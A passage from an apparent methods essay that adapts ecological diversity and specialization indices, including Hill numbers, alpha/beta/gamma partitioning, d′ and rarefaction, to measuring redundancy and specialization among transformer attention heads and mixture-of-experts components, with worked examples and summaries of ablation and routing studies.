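Measuring similarity from weights doesn't require a sample of text, but different formulas can pick out different pairs. Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, compared two such formulas in GPT-2 small. The two scores had correlations of 0.84 to 0.89 over all pairs, but only −0.25 to 0.19 among pairs in the top 3 per cent on either score. Selecting top pairs weakens a correlation even when two scores broadly agree, but a researcher looking for the closest pairs would still get quite different lists. Both formulas compare what an earlier head writes with what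 a later head reads, so a high score suggests that two heads communicate rather than duplicate each other.

#### Negative cosines

Attention weights are never negative, so the cosine between two attention patterns always lies between 0 and 1. Outputs can point in opposite directions, which gives a negative cosine, and Leinster and Cobbold's formula does not allow for that. Suppose heads A and B write exactly opposite vectors and the other two heads are unrelated to them and to each other. The order-2 diversity depends on what the researcher does with the cosine of −1:

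| Treatment | Order-2 diversity of four heads |
|---|---|
| Leave it at −1 | 8 |
| Replace it with 0 | 4 |
| Use the absolute value | 2.67 |
| Rescale every cosine as (1 + cosine)/2 | 1.78 |

The first result is impossible for an effective number, since four heads can't count as eight. The last is low because rescaling gives unrelated heads a similarity of 0.5. Replacing negative values with 0 makes most sense for measuring redundancy, because a head can't replace one that writes the opposite vector. Taking the absolute value makes more sense for counting directions, and the Vendi score in effect does the same. With the original cosines it gives 2.83, the same as if the two opposite heads were identical.

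#### The scale of similarity

Some comparisons produce a distance d instead of a similarity. Leinster and Cobbold convert it with

similarity = exp(−u × d)

where the user chooses the scale parameter u. A small u makes everything look alike and a large u makes everything look distinct. Suppose A and B are 0.2 apart and every other pair of heads is 2 apart:

| u | Similarity of A and B | Similarity of other pairs | Order-2 diversity |
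|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.98 | 0.82 | 1.13 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.14 | 2.29 |
| 10 | 0.14 | 0.00 | 3.75 |

The heads are the same in every row, but the layer appears to have between about one and nearly four of them. Leinster and Cobbold recommend plotting diversity against both q and u.

The kind of similarity used also affects Vendi scores in real studies. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) calculated Vendi scores for every set of five language models out of 38, so the scores could range from 1 to 5. The score needed to reach the top 200 sets was 1.01 to 1.02 with one kind of similarity and 1.62 to 2.10 with another. The study therefore uses the scores only to rank sets within each kind of similarity. Studies of heads should probably do the same unless they have an independent reason for choosing a scale.

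### Indices based on traits

Ecologists can also work directly with traits, such as a plant's height or a bird's beak length, without a similarity matrix. Petchey and Gaston (2002) group species into a tree by their traits and add up the branch lengths. An exact duplicate adds no length, so it doesn't change the total. Leinster and Cobbold criticize this index for ignoring abundance.

Villéger, Mason and Mouillot (2008) treat each species as a point in a space with one axis per trait, and calculate three numbers. Functional richness is the volume of the smallest convex shape that contains all the points. Functional evenness describes how regularly the species and their abundances fill that volume, and functional divergence describes how much of the abundance lies towards its edges. Keeping the three separate avoids having to weight them in a single score.

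The volume is hard to apply to network components because it requires more points than axes. Thirty-two heads described by 100 traits have a volume of zero, however different they are, so a researcher would have to reduce the traits to a few axes first. The volume also depends only on the outermost points, so one unusual head can change it more than twenty ordinary ones. A two-dimensional version did worst of the measures Su and colleagues tested. The total length of the shortest network of lines joining all the points, which resembles Petchey and Gaston's sum of branches, did much better. They recommended it as one of two measures for detecting the number of categories, and as the only one for detecting how far apart the categories were.

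### A score for redundancy

Functional redundancy is the extent to which different types do the same job. A common way for ecologists to measure it is

redundancy = 1 − Q/D

where Q is Rao's quadratic entropy and D is the Gini–Simpson index. If all types are wholly distinct, Q equals D and redundancy is 0. For the four heads with two exact copies, D is 0.75 and Q is 0.625, so redundancy is 0.17. At a similarity of 0.8 it is 0.13.

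The formula reduces to the average similarity of two draws of different types. Four equally weighted heads make six pairs, and one of the six is identical, so the redundancy is 0.17. Kerce and Fox's specialization score for heads, the average of one minus the cosine over all pairs, therefore equals Q/D, so specialization and redundancy always add up to 1.

Averaging over pairs makes the score insensitive to duplicates in large layers. If a layer has 32 equally weighted heads made up of 16 identical pairs, with no similarity between heads from different pairs, half the heads are spare. But only 16 of the 496 possible pairs are identical, so the redundancy score is 0.03. Comparing two effective numbers is a better guide. The plain Hill number is 32 and Leinster and Cobbold's diversity is 16 at every order, so accounting for similarity removes half of the apparent variety. For the four-head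 layer, the same comparison at q = 2 gives a reduction of 1 − 2.67/4, or 0.33.

### Redundancy as insurance

Ecologists often describe redundancy as insurance, because if one species declines, another that does the same job may take over. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* similarly treats redundancy among attention heads as functional rather than wasteful, because it lets a model keep working when some heads fail.

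Much of the early evidence came from pruning studies in 2019. In one, researchers removed each of the 48 attention heads in a six-layer translation model, one at a time, and only 17 of the removals lowered quality substantially. They then pruned the least important heads, remeasuring the rest after each removal in case they had begun to compensate. The final model needed only 21 per cent of the original attention parameters.

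More recent work suggests that larger models tolerate the loss of heads better. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) studied how two language models use context to interpret ambiguous words. Removing heads did about 30 times more damage in a model with 14 million parameters than in one with 410 million. The paper tentatively offers overlap between heads as one explanation. But the larger model has 16 times as many heads, so each one is a smaller part of the whole even without overlap.

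None of these results shows that the removable heads were duplicates. Researchers often call a head redundant only because it has little influence. *MLLMs Hallucinate when Information Distribution Drifts in Synergy Heads* (2026) uses the word for heads whose replacement barely changes the layer's output. Sok and colleagues suggest that heads in which each position attends only to itself are redundant because they bring in no information from other positions. A model may be able to lose such heads, but they would not compensate for the loss of any other head.

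#### Telling substitutes from partners

Joint ablation can distinguish heads that could replace each other from heads that depend on each other. The table shows the damage in three simple cases:

| Relationship between A and B | Remove A | Remove B | Remove both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate jobs | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Either can do the job alone | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| The job needs both | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Removing two substitutes together does more damage than the sum of removing each alone, while removing two partners together does less. The bottom row also shows why similar ablation effects are a poor sign of redundancy. If two heads depend on each other, removing either one harms exactly the same predictions, but neither can replace the other.

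Researchers don't always interpret the sign this way. *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) studied a transformer that classifies sprays of particles from collisions. The paper treats two heads as redundant when removing both does less damage than the sum of the damage from removing each alone, because when one head is missing the other partly compensates. But compensation should make the joint damage larger than the sum, since it reduces the damage from each separate removal. Two of the model's heads do write very similar outputs, with a cosine of 0.92, but joint damage smaller than the sum would not confirm that they are substitutes.

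#### Heads that compensate

The best-documented substitutes are in GPT-2 small. Given a sentence such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Three heads called name movers help copy the right name to the output. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, removed all three and measured the margin between the model's raw scores for the two names. The margin fell only from 2.57 to 2.29, because eight backup heads raised their combined direct contribution from 0.57 to 1.68. When they held the backups at their usual outputs, the margin fell by a further 0.57. Removing the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times the damage expected from their separate effects.

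Gong and colleagues also prove that a completely dormant backup can be impossible to distinguish from a useless head using any score computed from one head at a time in the intact model. Their method measures how much the effect of removing a head grows after the name movers are also removed. It identified the eight backups with an AUROC of 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best single-head score they tested on the intact model.

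The proof doesn't cover comparisons between heads, so similarity measures could still find backups. A score based on which heads are active together found them almost as well, at 0.93. However, removing its top eight choices reproduced the effect of removing the real backups less accurately. Similarity can therefore suggest candidates, but joint ablation has to confirm them.

It is less clear how far this extends beyond one task in one small model. The growth score agreed with directly measured compensation in 11 of 12 further tests on GPT-2 small, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. The method also requires the researcher to decide in advance which heads to remove first.

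Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, dispute the idea that backup components do nothing until the main signal falls below some level, then switch on. They asked four language models whether statements were true or false, and found one or two neurons in each that carried just over half of the effect on the answer. When they weakened those neurons' signal in steps until it had reversed, the contributions of later components changed roughly in a straight line. Of 81 components, 68 had a reliable slope. Ahmad and colleagues call 52 of these counterweights, meaning that their contribution rises as the main signal falls.

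Many of these counterweights push against the right answer in the intact model, and removing the main signal weakens that opposition. A counterweight is therefore not a copy of the component it appears to replace. The evidence is mostly from one task, and Ahmad and colleagues chose the components because their weights promote or suppress words related to truth. But they found the same pattern in GPT-2 small on the name task, where seven of the ten heads they could test followed a straight line and all seven were counterweights.

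The two studies agree more than their descriptions suggest. The backups in Gong and colleagues' experiment already contributed 0.57 before any removal, and they responded more strongly as more name movers were removed, which fits a gradual response at least as well as a switch. The disagreement matters for measurement because a similarity matrix built from outputs would miss counterweights, the components that push the answer the other way. A counterweight may well have a negative cosine with the component it compensates for, and under the usual treatments of negative values it would appear either unrelated or a duplicate.

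Compensation can also change with training. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) found that the longer GPT-2 was fine-tuned on the name task, the more it compensated for the loss of one of its name movers. The paper suggests that dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, may have helped more backups form, but does not test this.

Spare heads can also hurt performance. Sagitova, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026), in *Specialization of softmax attention heads*, analysed a simplified attention layer that must pick out one informative token among noise. Each head's attention weights must sum to one, so a redundant or poorly specialized head still adds to the output, and much of what it adds is noise. Scaling each head's output by a fixed factor helps only partly, because a head may be useful on one input and not on another. Performance improved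 when heads could effectively turn themselves off. At least in this setting, more redundancy may better protect a layer against losing a head but make it less accurate while all its heads are working.

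## Separating breadth within components from difference between them

Similarity scores measure only how much components overlap, and attention entropy measures only how broad each one is, so telling apart the three imaginary layers of twelve heads described earlier required both. Ecologists get both quantities from a single calculation that compares the variety within each site with the variety in all the sites pooled.

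### Alpha, beta and gamma

Alpha diversity is the variety of types within the average unit, gamma diversity is the variety in all units pooled, and beta diversity is how distinct the units are from each other. In a forest survey, the units could be plots and the types could be species. In a layer of attention heads, the units are heads and the types are the tokens they attend to. For experts, the types are kinds of input, such as subjects.

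Suppose head j has a weight wⱼ, where the weights of all the heads sum to one, and puts a share pᵢⱼ of its attention on token i. Pooling the heads gives token i a share of

p̄ᵢ = Σ wⱼ pᵢⱼ

where the sum covers all the heads. The alpha entropy is the weighted average of the heads' own entropies, and the gamma entropy is the entropy of the pooled shares:

alpha entropy = Σ wⱼ Hⱼ

gamma entropy = −Σ p̄ᵢ ln p̄ᵢ

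Gamma entropy minus alpha entropy is beta entropy, known in information theory as mutual information. Suppose we pick a head at random and then sample a token according to that head's attention. Our uncertainty about the token is the gamma entropy if we don't know which head was picked, and on average the alpha entropy if we do. Beta is therefore the average amount by which knowing the head reduces our uncertainty about the token. Knowing the token reduces our uncertainty about the head by the same average amount, so beta can't exceed our original uncertainty about the head, which is ln N for N equally weighted heads.

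Taking exponentials turns the sum into a product:

alpha diversity × beta diversity = gamma diversity

Beta diversity is therefore an effective number of distinct heads. With equal weights, it ranges from 1, when all the heads attend in the same way, to N, when no two heads attend to the same token. Ecologists had argued over whether gamma is the sum of alpha and beta or their product. Jost pointed out that both sides were right, since alpha and beta add when expressed as entropies and multiply when expressed as effective numbers.

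The calculation separates the three layers of twelve heads:

| Layer | Alpha | Beta | Gamma |
|---|---|---|---|
| All heads on the first token | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Each head on a different token | 1 | 12 | 12 |
| All heads spread evenly over 100 tokens | 100 | 1 | 100 |

Partial overlap gives a value in between. If one head splits its attention evenly between tokens 1 and 2, and another between tokens 2 and 3, the alpha entropy is 0.69 and the gamma entropy is 1.04. The difference is 0.35, so the two heads count as 1.41 distinct heads. Exact duplicates count only once. A layer of six pairs of identical heads, with no tokens shared between pairs, has a beta diversity of 6, and calculating this doesn't require a similarity matrix.

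### Why a ratio of entropies exaggerates similarity

We can also describe how alike the heads are by the share of the layer's variety that the average head contains. Dividing the alpha entropy by the gamma entropy doesn't give this share, though ecologists often calculated it that way for species. Jost shows why with two imaginary bird communities, one in Costa Rica and one in Indonesia. Each has 50 equally common species and they share none, so the average community contains half of the combined total of 100.

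| Index | Alpha ÷ gamma, raw index | Alpha ÷ gamma, effective numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Richness | 50/100 = 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Shannon entropy | 3.91/4.61 = 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Gini–Simpson | 0.98/0.99 = 0.99 | 0.50 |

The two communities have no species in common, but the raw entropies give a similarity of 85 per cent and the Gini–Simpson index gives 99 per cent. The effective numbers give 50 per cent, the lowest possible result for two equally weighted communities.

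The error grows as the units get broader. For N equally weighted units with nothing in common, the ratio of entropies is H/(H + ln N), where H is the alpha entropy, and this approaches 1 as H increases. Suppose no two of twelve heads attend to the same token. The ratio is 0.39 if each head spreads its attention evenly over 5 tokens and 0.71 if each spreads it evenly over 500, though the heads are equally distinct. The ratio of effective numbers is one twelfth in both cases.

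Jost found the same distortion in a survey of 11,696 butterflies in a South American rainforest. On average, a species was more than 30 times as common in its preferred layer of the forest, canopy or understorey, as in the other. The raw Gini–Simpson ratio was still 0.95, which most ecologists would take to mean that the two layers were nearly the same. The ratio of effective numbers was 0.59, close to the minimum of 0.50.

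### Averaging before converting

To get alpha diversity, we average the heads' entropies and then take the exponential. Converting each entropy to an effective number before averaging can give an impossible result, in which the heads are more diverse on average than when pooled. Suppose one head puts all its attention on the first token, and another spreads its attention evenly over 100 tokens, including the first. Their effective numbers are 1 and 100, which average 50.5, but pooling the two heads with equal weight gives an effective number of about 19.4. Averaging the entropies first gives an alpha diversity of 10, which is below the pooled value.

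| Method | Alpha | Gamma | Beta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average the effective numbers | 50.5 | 19.4 | 0.39 |
| Average the entropies, then convert | 10 | 19.4 | 1.94 |

Averaging the effective numbers makes the average head broader than the whole layer and counts the two heads as only 0.39 of a head. Averaging the entropies avoids this because the entropy of a pool is never lower than the average entropy of its parts. Some ecologists had used results like this as an argument against effective numbers. Jost replied that the problem lies only in averaging them, and compared the correct procedure to working with variances and taking the square root at the end. The same order, averaging entropies first and converting to effective numbers afterward, applies when a study averages over many texts or images.

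The Gini–Simpson index is harder to split in this way. Jost considers three communities, A, B and C, that share no species, so any two are completely distinct. Yet subtracting alpha from gamma gives 0.205 for A and B, 0.155 for A and C, and 0.100 for B and C. The results differ because the index cannot exceed 1, so more diverse communities leave less room for gamma to rise above alpha. Jost derives another formula that correctly gives two distinct communities for every pair, but it works only when the communities have equal weights. In an example with weights of 0.7 and 0.3, alpha exceeds gamma, at 0.55 against 0.54. Shannon entropy gives a sensible beta diversity of 1.09 for the same example.

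Experts usually handle unequal shares of the tokens, so a researcher who wants to weight each expert by its use needs a measure that still works with unequal weights. This is a better reason to use order 1 than the arguments about counting features.

### Sixteen heads in an image model

*Training Vision Transformers to Focus* reports both entropies needed for this calculation, though it doesn't call them alpha and gamma. The study added two training objectives to DINOv2, which trains image models without labels by having a student network learn to match a teacher network's output. In the first objective, the teacher sees only a random box cropped from an image. The student sees the whole image but keeps only the five of its 16 last-layer heads that attend most to the box. In the second, the teacher sees the image with the box masked out, and the student keeps the five heads that attend most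 to the area outside the box.

The study gives both entropies as a fraction of the maximum. The images are 224 pixels wide and the patches 16 pixels wide, which gives 196 patches and a maximum entropy of ln 196, or 5.28. Multiplying by 5.28 and taking exponentials gives effective numbers:

| Training | Mean entropy per head | Entropy of averaged attention | Alpha (patches) | Gamma (patches) | Beta (heads) |
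|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 0.8841 | 0.9265 | 106 | 133 | 1.25 |
| With the added objectives | 0.7492 | 0.9166 | 52 | 126 | 2.42 |

The average head became half as broad, while the heads together still covered almost as much of the image, so the number of distinct heads nearly doubled. The study draws much the same conclusion from the raw entropies, but those make it hard to judge the size of the change. The ratio of the entropies would suggest that the average head contains 95 per cent of the layer's variety with DINOv2 and 82 per cent with the added objectives, whereas the ratio of the effective numbers gives 80 and 41 per cent.

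Broad heads in a small image can't differ much, which limits the beta diversity of the 16 heads. Gamma cannot exceed 196 patches, so if the average head covers 52 of them, beta cannot exceed 196/52, or 3.8, compared with the measured 2.42. For DINOv2 the limit is 1.8. Jost describes alpha and beta as independent, which holds when the number of species is unlimited. With a fixed number of patches, narrower heads raise the limit on beta, so some of the increase from 1.25 to 2.42 may come from narrowing alone, as in Kerce and Fox's models.

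If sixteen heads each attended evenly to 52 randomly chosen patches, their beta diversity would be about 3.4. The trained heads therefore overlap more than they would with random placement, probably because photographs tend to have their subject near the centre. The calculation also treats all patches as completely distinct, so two heads that attend to neighbouring patches count as no more similar than two that attend to opposite corners.

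When the heads were more distinct, the average overlap with the correct outline rose from 63.7 to 67.3 per cent on a test of separating objects from their background. But accuracy at classifying images by comparing them with similar ones fell from 81.7 to 80.3 per cent.

### Balanced experts can still specialize

Research on experts often reports how evenly the router distributes tokens among them, but an even load is compatible with complete specialization or none at all. For example, a model might have four experts and receive tokens from four equally common subjects. If each expert handles a different subject, each gets a quarter of the tokens and the mutual information between expert and subject is ln 4, which corresponds to four distinct experts. If the router picks experts at random, each still gets about a quarter of the tokens, but the mutual information is 0 and there is effectively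 one expert.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Let's Scale Step by Step*, measured load imbalance and specialization separately in a model with 155 billion parameters and 128 experts per layer. They measured imbalance as the busiest expert's load minus the average load, divided by the average. They measured specialization as the mutual information between expert and domain, divided by the entropy of the domains. The seven domains were English, mathematics, code, and a general-knowledge test in each of four languages (Korean, Japanese, Vietnamese and Chinese).

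Imbalance stayed fairly stable across most layers, while specialization increased with depth and peaked in the last few. The training penalty for uneven use may well weaken specialization, as Lasy and colleagues suggested, but Kim and colleagues' results show that specialization can occur even when the load is fairly even. Some of the difference between domains may come from question format, since each domain's benchmarks have their own layout.

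Kim and colleagues gave every domain the same weight, however many tokens it contained, so that large domains would not dominate. If two domains use entirely different experts, equal weights give a beta diversity of 2, but weighting by tokens gives only 1.22 when one domain makes up 95 per cent of the text. Equal weights are suited to testing whether the model treats the domains differently, and weights based on actual use to measuring how much the difference matters on typical text.

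Mutual information is symmetric, so its exponential is the effective number of distinct domains as well as of distinct experts, and it can't exceed the smaller of the two totals. With seven domains, 128 experts can't count as more than seven distinct ones, however specialized they are. Kim and colleagues explain that a score of 0.15 would mean that knowing which expert was chosen removes 15 per cent of the uncertainty about the domain. The entropy of seven equally common domains is 1.95, so the mutual information would be 0.29 and the effective number 1.34 out of seven.

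Converting to effective numbers also helps readers interpret percentage increases. *Elastic MoE* (2025) describes a training method that raised the mutual information between experts and three domains (mathematics, common sense and code) from 0.0473 to 0.0630, an increase of a third. If the logarithms are natural, the effective number of distinct domains rose only from 1.05 to 1.07, out of a possible 3.

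### The ceiling on normalized mutual information

Dividing mutual information by the entropy of the input types gives a score between 0 and 1, but the score can reach 1 only if there are enough experts. Suppose a researcher sorts text into 400 equally common clusters and a layer has eight experts. Even if each expert handles a separate set of 50 clusters, knowing the expert only narrows the input down to those 50. The mutual information is then ln 8, or 2.08, and the entropy of the clusters is ln 400, or 5.99, so the score cannot exceed 0.35.

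Dividing by the average of the two entropies, the experts' and the clusters', raises the ceiling but does not remove it:

| Experts, each with its own clusters | Divided by cluster entropy | Divided by average entropy | Beta diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.35 | 0.52 | 8 |
| 64 | 0.69 | 0.82 | 64 |

Both layers divide the clusters perfectly, but the normalized scores make the one with 64 experts look much more specialized. A score of 0.35 would be excellent for eight experts and mediocre for 64. Reporting beta diversity along with the number of experts avoids this confusion, as does dividing the mutual information by the largest value possible for that layer. The problem doesn't affect Kim and colleagues' results because they had far more experts than domains.

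### Comparing one component with its base rate

Mutual information describes a whole layer, but it is also an average over individual experts. Substituting the definition of the pooled shares into gamma minus alpha gives

mutual information = Σ wⱼ dⱼ, where dⱼ = Σ pᵢⱼ ln(pᵢⱼ / p̄ᵢ)

The quantity dⱼ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of expert j from the pool. For each type of input, we take the logarithm of its share of the expert's inputs divided by its share of the pool. The average of these logarithms over the inputs the expert handles is dⱼ. If the expert's mix of inputs is the same as the pool's, every ratio is 1 and dⱼ is 0.

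The pool is the expert's base rate, the mix of inputs on offer, and leaving it out can give misleading results. Suppose a layer's inputs are 70 per cent prose, 20 per cent code and 10 per cent mathematics:

| Expert's inputs | Shares | Normalized entropy | Divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same mix as the layer | 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.73 | 0 |
| Equal thirds | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 1 | 0.32 |
| Only prose | 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 0.36 |
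| Only mathematics | 0, 0, 1 | 0 | 2.30 |

The expert that copies the layer's mix is not specialized relative to the layer, but its entropy makes it look somewhat specialized. The expert with equal thirds looks completely unspecialized by entropy, even though the router sends it more than three times the usual share of mathematics. Entropy also gives the prose expert and the mathematics expert the same score, although a random token has a 70 per cent chance of being prose and only a 10 per cent chance of being mathematics.

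Entropy is still the right measure of how varied an expert's inputs are, while divergence shows whether the router selects those inputs.

Kim and colleagues calculated divergences for domains instead of experts, by comparing the experts used for each domain with those used for all domains combined. Expert use for code already stood out in the early layers. For languages other than English, it stayed close to the combined pattern until the last few layers and then diverged sharply, which the single score for each layer would not have shown.

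Averages can also hide a rare specialist. If the mathematics-only expert handles 1 per cent of the tokens, it adds only 0.023 to the mutual information, which raises the number of distinct experts by about 2 per cent. Listing each expert's divergence would make the specialist easy to find.

Entropy and mutual information can appear to give conflicting results when used to compare routers. Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026), in *Cosine-Similarity Routing with Semantic Anchors for Interpretable Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*, trained small models with 256 experts in each of four layers. One router chose experts by the cosine between the token's vector and a learned vector for each expert, and the other was a standard linear router. The average normalized entropy of an expert's tokens was 0.330 with the cosine router and 0.366 with the linear one, and they describe the cosine router as 10 per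 cent more specialized. But normalized mutual information was almost the same, at 0.515 and 0.512, a difference smaller than the variation between training runs.

Both models processed the same text and used four experts per token, so their gamma entropies were equal. If the cosine router's experts had a lower use-weighted average entropy, its mutual information would have to be higher by the same amount. The mismatch may arise because a plain average over experts counts a rarely used expert as much as a heavily used one. Differences between training runs or in how the study normalized the entropies could also contribute.

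Ternovtsii and Bilak also asked three language models to rate how coherent each expert's tokens were. This time they accounted for the base rate by choosing the ten tokens with the highest value of ln(p/p̄), the logarithm that appears in the divergence. Without this step, words such as "the" would top many of the lists. The average ratings for the two routers were nearly the same. Experts with lower token entropy tended to get higher ratings, but entropy explained at most 12 per cent of the variation.

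### Pollinators and flowers

Ecologists reached the same measure while studying which insects visit which flowers. Many had judged how specialized an insect was by the number of plant species it visited or the diversity of its visits. Hurlbert, who also criticized the concept of species diversity, had objected that such measures ignore how common each resource is. An insect that visits flowers in proportion to their abundance is an opportunist, even if most of its visits go to one very common plant.

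Blüthgen, Menzel and Blüthgen (2006), in *Measuring specialization in species interaction networks*, took this into account with an index called d′. It starts from the divergence defined above, with insects in place of experts and plants in place of input types. A plant's base rate is its share of all recorded visits. *Impacts of Urbanization Undermine Nestedness of the Plant–Arbuscular Mycorrhizal Fungal Network*, which applies the index to plants and the fungi in their roots, gives the rescaling as

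d′ = (d − d_min) / (d_max − d_min)

so that 0 means a generalist and 1 a complete specialist. The minimum can be above 0 because visits come in whole numbers. An insect recorded only once can't match the mix of flowers, since its single visit goes to a single plant.

Their second index, H2′, describes the whole network. It starts from the entropy of all insect–plant pairs, H2:

H2′ = (H2_max − H2) / (H2_max − H2_min)

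The maximum and minimum are the highest and lowest entropies possible when every insect and every plant keeps its observed number of visits. Entropy is highest when an insect's species has no effect on which plant it visits, and H2 falls below that maximum by the mutual information between insect and plant. H2′ is therefore the observed mutual information as a share of the largest amount that these visit totals allow. Eight experts that divide 400 clusters perfectly would score 1, so H2′ avoids the ceiling that affects other normalized scores. *Geographical variation in the heterogeneity of mutualistic networks* also subtracts the average H2′ of 1,000 randomized networks.

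Blüthgen and colleagues tested the indices on two published sets of observations:

| Measure | British meadows | Argentinean forests |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded visits | 2,183 | 5,285 |
| Share of possible insect–plant pairs seen at least once | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| H2′ | 0.24 | 0.63 |
| Average d′ of insects, weighted by visits | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| Average d′ of plants, weighted by visits | 0.27 | 0.53 |

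The two networks look alike if we count only which pairs occur, but counting how often each pair occurs shows that the Argentinean one is far more specialized. The five most visited plants and five most active insects accounted for 74 per cent of the visits there, compared with 44 per cent in Britain. A study of experts would have the same problem if it only listed the subjects from which each expert had ever received a token. An expert that gets 99 per cent of its tokens from one subject and the rest from another would look the same as one that gets half from each.

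The d′ values contain information that H2′ does not. In Argentina, insects with more visits tended to be more specialized (correlation 0.65), but Britain showed no significant relationship. The British plants were also more specialized than the insects that visited them. It would be just as useful to know whether a neural network's busiest experts are specialists, and whether some subjects depend on a few experts even though most experts handle many subjects.

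### What an expert reads and what it writes

The closest counterpart to d′ in research on experts comes from Herbst and colleagues. To test their view that experts are narrow task specialists, they compared each expert with a base rate for its layer. They sorted the vocabulary into 10 to 5,000 clusters of similar tokens and ran a million tokens of text through the models. They then recorded which clusters of input tokens the router sent to each expert and which clusters the expert's output made more likely as the next token.

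They used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is the average divergence of the expert and the base rate from the distribution halfway between them. It equals the mutual information when the expert and the base rate are treated as two equally weighted units. With logarithms to base two, the divergence runs from 0 to 1, and raising 2 to the power of the divergence gives a beta diversity between 1 and 2. They also subtracted the score an expert would get from drawing the same number of tokens at random, because small samples diverge from the base rate by chance.

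Three experts in OLMoE show why inputs and outputs need separate scores:

| Expert's apparent role | Input, 10 clusters | Input, 5,000 clusters | Output, 10 clusters | Output, 5,000 clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closing brackets in LaTeX | 0.012 | 0.065 | 0.049 | 0.349 |
| Terms from role-playing games | 0.028 | 0.102 | 0.106 | 0.417 |
| Fragments of Asian and African names | 0.112 | 0.176 | 0.033 | 0.130 |

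The LaTeX expert receives a mix of tokens close to the base rate, so a score based on routing alone would class it as a generalist. Its outputs are much more distinctive, at 0.349 with 5,000 clusters, corresponding to a beta diversity of 1.27 out of 2. The expert for names has the opposite pattern. The router is selective about which tokens it sends there, but the expert promotes a wide range of word fragments.

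Herbst and colleagues calculate the base rate as a plain average over experts, so it can differ from the mix of tokens in the text. Suppose one expert handles 900 tokens, 80 per cent of them prose and 20 per cent code, and another handles 100 tokens, all code. The text is 72 per cent prose, and the first expert's divergence from it is 0.006. The plain average of the two experts is 40 per cent prose, and the first expert's divergence from that is 0.12. The plain average is reasonable for measuring how unusual an expert is compared with the others, but d′ and the link to mutual information require a base rate weighted by use.

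Scores also depend on the number of clusters, because splitting clusters into smaller ones can never lower a divergence. Suppose the base rate is an even mix of four topics, two from biology and two from law, and an expert gets half its tokens from one biology topic, none from the other, and a quarter from each law topic. Its divergence is 0 when measured across the two subjects and 0.35 nats when measured across the four topics. Herbst and colleagues found that late-layer outputs looked far more specialized with 5,000 clusters than with 10, and took this as strong evidence that experts perform narrow tasks instead of covering broad subjects. They made new clusters at each level instead of splitting the old ones, so a score can occasionally fall, but it will generally rise for any expert that is selective within a subject. The rise alone is therefore weaker evidence than it seems.

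*Diversity indices for ecological networks* similarly recommends calculating alpha, beta and gamma at several levels of grouping, from single species to groups that share a position in the food web. For experts, comparisons at a fixed number of clusters are easier to interpret than the rise from one level to the next. With 5,000 clusters, the LaTeX expert scores more than five times as high on its outputs as on its inputs. This is better evidence that the expert performs a narrow task than the increase from 0.049 to 0.349 between levels.

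## Sample size, dictionary size and scale

Herbst and colleagues had to subtract the divergence that small samples produce by chance. Richness, entropy and effective numbers also need correcting, because they tend to rise as a researcher examines more text and finds rare types. Chao, Gotelli and colleagues (2014), in *Rarefaction and extrapolation with Hill numbers*, point out that this affects Hill numbers of every order, though less severely as q increases.

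Suppose a layer has ten common components with shares of 0.05 each and 1,000 rare ones with shares of 0.0005 each. If a researcher draws components at random and calculates the effective numbers from the observed shares, typical results are:

| Draws | q = 0 | q = 1 | q = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 59 | 42 | 28.6 |
| 1,000 | 404 | 120 | 38.1 |
| 10,000 | 1,003 | 190 | 39.5 |
| True value | 1,010 | 200 | 39.6 |

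After 1,000 draws, the researcher has seen only 40 per cent of the components. But the effective number at q = 2 is within 4 per cent of its true value, because it depends almost entirely on the ten common components.

At q = 2 there is a simple correction. Instead of squaring the observed shares, we calculate the chance that two different draws from the sample match:

Σ X(X − 1) / (n(n − 1))

where X is the number of draws of each type and n is the total. On average this equals the true Σp² at any sample size.

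Entropy is harder to correct. The Miller–Madow correction adds (types seen − 1)/(2n), which raises the effective number after 1,000 draws from 120 to 147, well short of 200. Hashino and Tsukuda (2026), in *Estimating the Shannon Entropy Using the Pitman-Yor Process*, note that this correction and another common one do poorly when the sample is small relative to the number of types. Their alternative sets aside part of the total for unseen types and models how that part is divided. It did well in their simulations, but the sample contains little information about how the unseen part is really divided.

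### Equal sample sizes

The oldest remedy is to compare samples of the same size. Hurlbert gave the exact formula for the number of species we should expect in a smaller sample, a method called rarefaction:

expected species = Σ [1 − C(N − Nᵢ, n) / C(N, n)]

Here N is the number of individuals collected, Nᵢ is the number belonging to species i, n is the size of the smaller sample, and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the probability that the smaller sample misses species i. For example, if two of ten individuals belong to a species, a random sample of five will miss it with probability 56/252, or about 0.22.

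A comparison at one sample size doesn't settle which community is richer, because the curves of expected species against sample size can cross. When types are equally common, most of them appear early in sampling and few are left to find, whereas a community with many rare types keeps yielding new ones. In the earlier example, the layer with eight equal components had the higher expected count after six draws but the lower one after seven. Hurlbert quotes a warning from Yule, who compared authors' vocabularies in 1944, that one author may use twice as many different words as another in samples of a given length without having twice the vocabulary. Hurlbert therefore recommended plotting the whole curve.

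### Equal coverage

Chao and Jost (2012), in *Coverage-based rarefaction and extrapolation*, proposed comparing samples that are equally complete instead of equally large. A sample of a given size may include nearly every species in a community that has few, but only a small part of the species in a community that has many, so comparing samples of equal size tends to understate the difference in species richness.

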